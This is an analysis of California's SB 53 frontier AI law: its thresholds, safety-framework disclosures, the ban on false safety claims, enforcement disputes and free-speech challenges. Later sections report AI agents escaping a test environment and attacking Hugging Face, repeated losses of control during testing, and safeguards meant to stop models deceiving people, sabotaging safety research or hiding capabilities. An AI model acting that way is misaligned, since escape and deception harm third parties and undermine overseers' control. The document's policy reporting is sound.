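Three imaginary companies show how the thresholds for computing power and revenue combine.

| Company | Training operations | Revenue last year | Safety framework | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | Yes | Full, with risk summaries |
| Birch | 3 × 10^26 | $80 million | No | Basic, seven items |
| Cedar | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No | None |

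Alder passes both thresholds, so it must meet every requirement described above. Birch trained its model with 50% more computing than Alder, yet it can release that model without publishing anything about catastrophic risk. Cedar is by far the richest of the three but doesn't have to publish anything, because its model used only half the act's computing threshold.

Small changes can move a company across these thresholds. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so Cedar would become a large frontier developer if it used another 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model. It would also become one as soon as it began training a new model that it intended to take past 10^26 operations. Birch would have to publish a framework if a company with $1 billion in revenue bought it, because affiliates' revenue counts too. A start-up that lightly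 adapts someone else's frontier model appears to stay outside the law, since the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

Few real companies resemble Alder. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model comes within several orders of magnitude of the threshold, which is probably wrong. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts already put a few models over the threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon.

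### What the design offers free-market critics

Alder can release its model without a licence or an official's approval. If Alder thinks of a better test next year, it can adopt that test without waiting for a regulator to rewrite a rule, although it has to publish the change. Birch loses perhaps a few days of one employee's time, and most AI companies lose nothing.

The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation makes roughly this case in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment, and that the law avoids inventing arbitrary standards by pointing companies to existing national and international ones. It also sees value in collecting information before anyone writes firmer rules, because experts haven't agreed on how to define dangerous behaviour in a model. Anthropic, one of the companies covered, likewise praised the law's flexibility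 and its exemption for smaller firms.

The framework SB 53 requires is mostly about disasters that haven't happened, although the law's incident reports cover events that have. Reason Foundation therefore goes too far when it describes the law as building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. A critic who wants proof of harm before any rule can still object to the framework.

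### An ageing threshold

Reason Foundation's main worry is that a fixed threshold will go out of date. It cites a historical rate at which algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months, so that developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. At that rate, the computing needed after *m* months to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2026 is

10^26 × 2^(−*m*/16).

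By May 2027, 16 months later, Cedar's 5 × 10^25 operations would be enough. By January 2030, the figure would fall to 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the legal threshold. The law would then no longer cover all capable new models, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

Some risky models already fall below SB 53's computing threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that it excluded the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that attackers could hijack them far more easily than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold for models that pose systemic risk at 10^25 operations, which would be low enough to include Cedar's.

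SB 53 tries to deal with this by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though only the Legislature can change the thresholds. The department must consider international and federal thresholds, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The committee expects that the department could propose tests based on a model's abilities rather than on computing or revenue. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it isn't clear whether the department has submitted it early.

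An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, one of several changes the committee says they made to address opponents' concerns. Letting an official reset the threshold would keep it current, but companies would be less sure whether the law would apply to them next year. Free-market critics who distrust official discretion probably have to accept a threshold that is sometimes wrong.

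### Trade secrets and costs

In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a duty to justify redactions protects companies less than having no duty to disclose sensitive information. That is true, but the difference looks small, because a developer may withhold the secret itself and can keep the explanation vague if a fuller one would reveal it. The groups also acknowledged that amendments had reduced the detail required in the framework and the transparency report. Their remaining worry about leaks was mainly that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the confidential summaries sent to the state.

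The cost to the state is modest. The Assembly's floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), estimates that the Office of Emergency Services would spend in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, plus possibly significant one-time costs for the system that receives incident reports. The yearly review of definitions might cost the Department of Technology hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the Department of Justice hires staff to enforce the law, it would spend at least a few hundred thousand more.

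The analysis doesn't estimate what companies will spend. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalize practices that it and many rivals already followed, so the added cost may be low for established developers. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue without a safety team would have more to do. National Law Review advises companies first to check whether the law applies to them and then to build the internal governance it requires, which takes more work than drafting a web page.

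The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The request was reasonable, and granting it would have done the public little harm where the violation was a late or incomplete document. The act scales the penalty to the severity of the violation, which should protect a company from a large fine for forgetting to list a language.

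### What companies promised before the law took effect

Reason Foundation also worries that the reports will become a formality and nobody will learn much from them. Two studies of published frameworks offer some evidence on this.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organization SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers just before SB 53 took effect, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

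The researchers also calculated that a company matching the highest score on every criterion would get 54 percent overall, three times the median. Much of the gap comes from governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep their discretion over serious steps such as pausing development.

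These are low scores on a demanding set of criteria. The criteria follow an approach to risk management that SaferAI's Siméon Campos helped write, and a young industry was bound to score badly when compared with nuclear power. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document would look worse than it is. They don't measure compliance with SB 53, which requires much less. But SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so it depends on those frameworks being specific. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't use them to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments.

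The twelve companies had published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before any American law required them to, so a libertarian could fairly ask what the mandate adds. For companies that already publish, it mainly makes the promises enforceable and stops them from quietly taking the frameworks down. Anthropic argued in its letter that without the bill, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

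### What they have published since

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. It is separate from the company's older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

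Several companies have revised their main safety policies since then. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much a reader could learn about such revisions from the companies' own explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether a reader could tell from the company's changelog, announcement or other account that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

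Eight pairs came with an account of the changes. They contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts clearly identified 140, hinted at 134 and left out 118 (30 percent). A reader relying on these accounts would have missed all or part of 64 percent of the changes. The next table gives Zhu's counts for five revisions published in 2026. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

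| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

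Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48 percent. In the five revisions above, companies added slightly more commitments than they weakened. These counts don't measure importance, however, and a new commitment may matter less than the one it replaces.

Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Their accounts failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Almost all of this difference comes from changes that the accounts only vaguely hinted at. If a hint counts as disclosure, the rates fall to 33 and 30 percent, so the evidence that companies hide bad news is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

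Meta's policy used to rule out releasing a model with a "high" level of risk, but the new version allows it with sufficient safeguards. Its changelog said so plainly, and a disclosure law can hardly require more. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to every twelve. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both require a review at least once a year, so a legal minimum seems to have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily.

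xAI's previous version had required a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. The June 2026 version replaced that number with general language about acceptable risk, and Zhu found no published account of the revision. SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification, but because the act leaves "material" undefined, a missing account does not by itself prove a violation.

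The law has not obviously made revisions easier to follow. The accounts did not clearly identify 60 percent of changes in the three pairs completed before 2026 and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. As Zhu acknowledges, eight pairs are too few to show that the law had any effect. The comparison is also a poor test of SB 53 because, for Anthropic, it tracks the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the document the company wrote for California.

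One problem with that separation is that a company can put cautious promises in the document that the state enforces and ambitious ones in the other, although California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both. Anthropic's older policy had planned for "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned" to test the company's security. After the revision, the nearest equivalent was a passage in the compliance framework about regular tests and independent review, and the announcement did not mention the move.

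Zhu's numbers also need some caution. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced them clearly. Agreement on that second question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, although the overall percentages changed by only a few points.

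Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would provide most of this information. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for the large one in the table. When Zhu traced a later revision of the same policy, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's summaries clearly identified only three. Redlines cost almost nothing and set no safety standard, so a free-market critic who accepts the 30-day rule has little reason to oppose them.

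### The case that description proves little

Other critics think the whole design is too weak. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act's transparency as only "Partial", because it produces plenty of disclosure without any check that readers understand it. It also faults the act for having no dedicated regulator, not specifying how developers should test their safeguards, and not requiring them to keep validating their models. The complaint about testing is central to the act's design, but some of the other low marks are for things a law on catastrophic risk was never meant to cover, such as intellectual property in training data.

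Alder's transparency report might say that experts tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons and found no serious risk. Alder has to summarize the assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to publish the test questions or the evaluators' own conclusions. Readers can compare Alder's statement with its earlier promises, but they can't tell whether the tests were any good without the detailed records that SB 1047 would have required.

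Defenders of a disclosure-only law can reply that customers, insurers and rivals may ask Alder for more, and will notice if Alder used no outside evaluators. This pressure is weakest for catastrophic risk, because buyers bear little of that risk.

Reason Foundation shares some of this concern from the free-market side. It warns that if the filings become routine checklists, legislators may turn to heavier regulation. Free-market critics who want to keep the law narrow therefore have an interest in informative disclosures, and arguably in some way of checking them.

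A third-party audit, which legislators removed from the bill during drafting, would be one way to check whether a company follows its own framework. It would cost more than publication, and many libertarians would oppose forcing companies to hire an auditor. But the state would not have to choose a safety standard, because the auditor would use the company's own framework. An audit would do little about a vague framework, because an auditor can't easily find a breach of a promise to act "as appropriate".

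## The ban on false safety claims, and the free-speech limits on required ones

SB 53 requires no audit of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, so it relies on the threat of a lawsuit to deter false claims. Under the text in AGORA, no frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not misstate how they have implemented their frameworks or whether they comply with them.

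Free-market critics should find this ban the easiest part of the act to accept, because even a minimal state punishes fraud. The act's duties to disclose information and to keep published promises are harder for them to accept.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies wherever a company makes its statement, so a false claim could violate it in a product announcement, an interview or testimony to legislators as well as in a transparency report. It also covers exaggeration, so a developer that invented a frightening test result to make its model look powerful would violate it. False claims about other matters, such as privacy or the accuracy of medical advice, fall outside the ban unless they bear on catastrophic risk.

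A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer writes that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, because the model failed every standard test, and a harder test later shows that it can, the developer would probably not be liable. Good faith alone would not be enough if a manager sincerely made the same claim without reading the company's own results, which showed the opposite.

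The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The exception seems sensible in a field where experts disagree about how to test a model and honest predictions often turn out wrong.

A reader's comment on the online guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a company's safest course may be to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still publish a risk summary with each new model. But they don't have to give interviews or publish research on the subject, and cautious lawyers might discourage both. The exception helps only partly, because a company can't be sure beforehand what a court will find reasonable.

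The breadth of the ban could also create a constitutional problem. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about military medals, and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California would therefore have a strong case over a false claim in a sales brochure, but a weaker one over a chief executive's essay about whether AI could ever escape human control.

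Only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaking the ban, and only from large developers. This protects companies from private lawyers seeking the penalty on behalf of thousands of customers. But it also leaves the decision to one elected politician, which critics who distrust official discretion may not see as much of an improvement.

### How much the ban adds to existing law

Critics can fairly point out that fraud was already illegal. Whether existing law would be enough depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. Suppose Alder, the imaginary large developer from the previous section, announces that outside biologists tested whether its new model could help people make biological weapons, when no biologist ever saw the model.

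| | SB 53 | Common-law fraud | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deception rule | Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject of the statement** | Catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Any important fact | Anything likely to affect a buyer's decision | Anything a reasonable investor would think important |
| **State of mind** | No intent needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent to make someone rely on it | No intent needed | Intent, or in most courts recklessness |
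| **Reliance** | Not required | Required | Not required, if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable buyers | Required in private suits, not in the government's |
| **Loss** | Not required | Required | Not required | Required in private suits, not in the government's |
| **Who sues** | Attorney General | The person deceived | The FTC | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| **Money at stake** | Up to $1 million per violation | Damages, sometimes punitive | Usually no fine for a first violation | Damages or government penalties |

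A hospital that bought Alder's model could sue for common-law fraud, but it would have to prove that it relied on the announcement and lost money as a result. The family of someone killed in an attack planned with the model would have no fraud claim if it had never read the announcement. The family might sue for negligence instead, but it would have to prove that Alder's carelessness contributed to the death.

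The FTC has an easier task. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is unlawful if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect which product they buy or how they use it. But buyers bear only a small part of a catastrophic risk, so a lie about a weapons test may not change what they buy. The commission presumes that explicit claims are material, though Alder could try to rebut this by showing that its customers care only about how well the model writes code.

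SB 53 closes this gap because its ban applies even when a false statement has no connection to a purchase. The law doesn't define "materially", so a court would have to decide whether a false statement must matter to customers, regulators or the public at large.

Securities law protects Alder's investors even if the company is private, but they would have to show that Alder lied knowingly or recklessly and that the lie caused their losses. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), the ban on misleading statements, just because a company stayed silent. The omission must make something else the company said misleading. Investors who want fast growth also might not object to a skipped safety test until a disaster happens.

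California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, is easier to use against an ordinary misleading sales claim than SB 53's ban. When the Attorney General sues under it for deception, he has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. He doesn't have to prove intent, reliance or loss, and the law has no general exception for good faith.

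The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations in one marketing campaign. Four hundred violations at that maximum would reach SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related false-advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

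SB 53's ban therefore adds fairly little to California law, though it does extend to statements unrelated to sales and allow a large fine for a single lie. The ban is more useful combined with the duty to publish, which gives a prosecutor specific statements to compare with the company's records.

### The duty to keep published promises

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. Deception law already enforces some voluntary promises of this kind. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had promised users their messages would disappear, although recipients could easily save them. But the FTC acted because users had been misled, whereas under SB 53 breaking the promise is itself a violation.

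Suppose Alder's framework promises an outside test of every model. On release day, Alder announces that it has skipped the test because a rival is about to launch. Alder hasn't deceived anyone, but it has violated SB 53 unless it changed its framework first.

The good-faith exception wouldn't help Alder, because it applies only to statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defence for claiming that it complied, but the act gives it no similar defence for failing to comply. A court could reduce the fine, since the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

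The state can therefore fine a company for what it does as well as for what it says, which makes "disclosure-only" a slightly misleading label. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes the act as providing accountability without prescriptive mandates, which is right in the sense that no official decides what a company must promise.

A company can, however, rewrite its promises at any time, which it could not do with an ordinary contract, and nobody has to approve the justification it publishes. In practice, the duty to comply requires a developer to change its framework before departing from it. A well-advised company can do this easily, but a careless one can still violate the duty.

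Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 shows how much freedom this leaves companies. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping what was probably the best-known safety promise any AI company had made.

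That policy is separate from the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53, so the duty to comply may not have applied to the pledge. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version with a reason, and commercial competition would presumably have been enough. Anthropic would have risked a penalty if it had secretly decided to ignore the pledge but kept it on its website, because that would have misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

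A free-market critic can defend this result because a company would be foolish to make a safety promise it could never withdraw, and because publication lets customers and employees react. But people who had counted on the pledge to restrain Anthropic in a race were entitled only to be told that it had been withdrawn.

The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, although the law discourages this to some extent. A company with a vague framework takes a legal risk if its advertising describes strict safeguards. Courts could also interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which might support that approach, but courts are usually reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule.

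Because the fine is small, it gives companies less reason to keep even a clear promise. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a promised test would delay a product that brings in a quarter of that, each week of delay costs about $2.4 million in revenue, more than twice the maximum penalty for one violation. The company would recover some of those sales later, and a prosecutor might count several violations. Still, the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

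### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's safety commitments.

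The framework called for extra safeguards on models with that rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

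OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its internal safety advisers, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

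A court would have to decide what the framework meant on the day of release. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI failed to comply, and its sincerity would affect only the size of the fine. OpenAI's claim that it complied would be judged separately, and the good-faith exception could well protect that claim if the framework's wording really was unclear.

The clarification causes some difficulty for OpenAI too. If it changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification. Otherwise, OpenAI needs to show that the original text already contained the condition about autonomy. The Midas Project's practical point is hard to answer, since OpenAI could easily have rewritten an ambiguous sentence before the release.

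The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By mid-November 2026, the Attorney General had not publicly brought a case over the model. The lack of a public case doesn't show that OpenAI complied, and it leaves other companies without a court ruling on how to interpret an unclear framework.

Outsiders made the accusation after comparing two published documents. That supports the case for disclosure, because without a published framework they would have had nothing to compare the release with. But they could not see the internal tests. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this weakness, arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions because the act has no systematic way to verify compliance.

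### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI later in the year, on 16 November, over a much more serious event. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

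The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

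These allegations closely resemble the conduct that SB 53 forbids, but the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. KQED explains that the act's incident-reporting duty is largely limited to events that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. A developer's duty to comply with its own framework has no such condition, so if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework about internal testing, that could be a violation even if nobody was hurt.

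The older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a fine. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Its complaint about being singled out has some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (CyberScoop,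 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). But sharing a weakness with rivals is no defence to a charge of misleading the public about it, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI misled the public.

Other states have used general laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 over ChatGPT, with claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, so suing an AI company for deception is not confined to one party. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the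 Hugging Face attack.

A libertarian can cite these cases as good evidence that the state doesn't need a special AI law to punish lies about safety. But they also show that existing law is not always less burdensome. In his nuisance claim, Bonta asks a court to weigh the social value of OpenAI's testing against the danger to everyone with an internet connection, which gives a judge far more discretion than SB 53 does. California cities and counties used the same kind of claim against former makers of lead paint and obtained a $305 million settlement in 2019. A company might reasonably prefer a narrow statute with a capped fine, but SB 53 adds duties to existing law without replacing it.

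The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, the Attorney General struggled to get basic facts even after opening an investigation. A stronger disclosure law might have put more of those facts on record beforehand, but it would also have required more speech.

### When the state may require speech

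American courts take seriously the libertarian objection that the state should not tell anyone what to say. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates the content of someone's speech. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it usually fails to do.

Courts review required commercial disclosures more leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the missing information, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services. Such a requirement is valid if it reasonably relates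 to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) set some limits on required disclosures. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services that the state provided and abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. This notice was factual, but the Court found it unjustified and too burdensome. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

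The conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, went further. A federal rule required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the required statement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015, but left in place the duties to investigate and file a report. It held that *Zauderer* covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the required phrase was in effect a confession of moral guilt.

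A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in those categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports were not commercial speech because they made a company state its position on contested political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules probably failed that test. California agreed in a settlement the next year not to enforce them. X Corp. did not defeat the separate duty to publish its terms of service.

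*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court had decided a few weeks earlier, may be closer to SB 53. California had required online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court found this probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harmful speech and pushed them to censor it.

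### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

A pending case tests a disclosure law written specifically for AI. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, a few days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. xAI's claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

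On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* rightly cautions that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional, because xAI had only failed to meet the demanding standard for emergency relief.

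xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law advanced an important interest in transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, sided with the state on the First Amendment claim. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Concern for free speech therefore doesn't commit anyone to xAI's side.

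The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Questions at a hearing do not reliably predict a judgment, and Bernal's ruling remains the latest decision.

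### How SB 53 would fare under these tests

The basic transparency report should easily survive a First Amendment challenge, because it consists of simple facts, such as a model's release date, that nobody seriously disputes and that take little effort to publish. A critic could argue from the conflict-minerals case that *Zauderer* doesn't apply to a web page that advertises nothing, but the Ninth Circuit reads *Zauderer* more broadly. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let the city require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radio-frequency exposure, and held that *Zauderer* covers interests other than preventing deception.

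The required summaries of risk assessments are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because they depend on the Legislature's definition of "catastrophic risk". Some AI researchers and executives consider parts of that definition science fiction, especially a model escaping human control. A company that agrees would still have to discuss the idea as though it deserved an official assessment. That resembles the reports in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, in which companies had to address contested subjects in categories the state chose.

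In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked California's required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators did not agree that it causes cancer. An AI company may have a similar objection to a rule that makes it describe a disputed risk from AI.

The state's best reply is that SB 53 requires a company to record what it did but lets it draw its own conclusions, whereas the glyphosate warning put the state's opinion on the seller's label. Alder can therefore report that it ran four tests, found no serious danger and considers the whole subject overblown. Each of those statements is either a fact about Alder's product or Alder's own opinion.

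The state could also distinguish *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, the two cases that look worst for it. Both involved judgements about which speech by other people was harmful, which is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. SB 53 mainly concerns whether a commercial product can help build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its operator's control. This is closer to the safety information about products that *NIFLA* did not question. The distinction is imperfect because a model's help with a weapon is usually text, and a company might argue that deciding what its model may write is an editorial choice.

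If a court found the summaries too controversial for *Zauderer* but still commercial speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would have to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest. The revenue threshold, the redactions and developers' freedom to choose their own tests would help show that the rule is narrow enough. The state would have more trouble proving that publication directly reduces the risk, because the evidence that readers act on disclosures is weak.

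The safety framework probably falls between the basic report and the risk summaries in how easy it is to defend. A description of how a company secures its model weights is a factual account of its business. The requirement to justify a material change is harder to defend, because the company must argue for its decision as well as report it. The state can again reply that it doesn't dictate the argument, and that a single honest sentence would probably satisfy the act.

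If a court struck down the required risk summaries, the rest of SB 53, including the ban on false statements and the basic report, could survive, because the act directs courts to keep any valid parts in force. That narrower law would suit a libertarian who objects mainly to compelled opinions, but it would give outsiders much less to check against a company's conduct.

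## Whistleblower protection and confidential reports to the state

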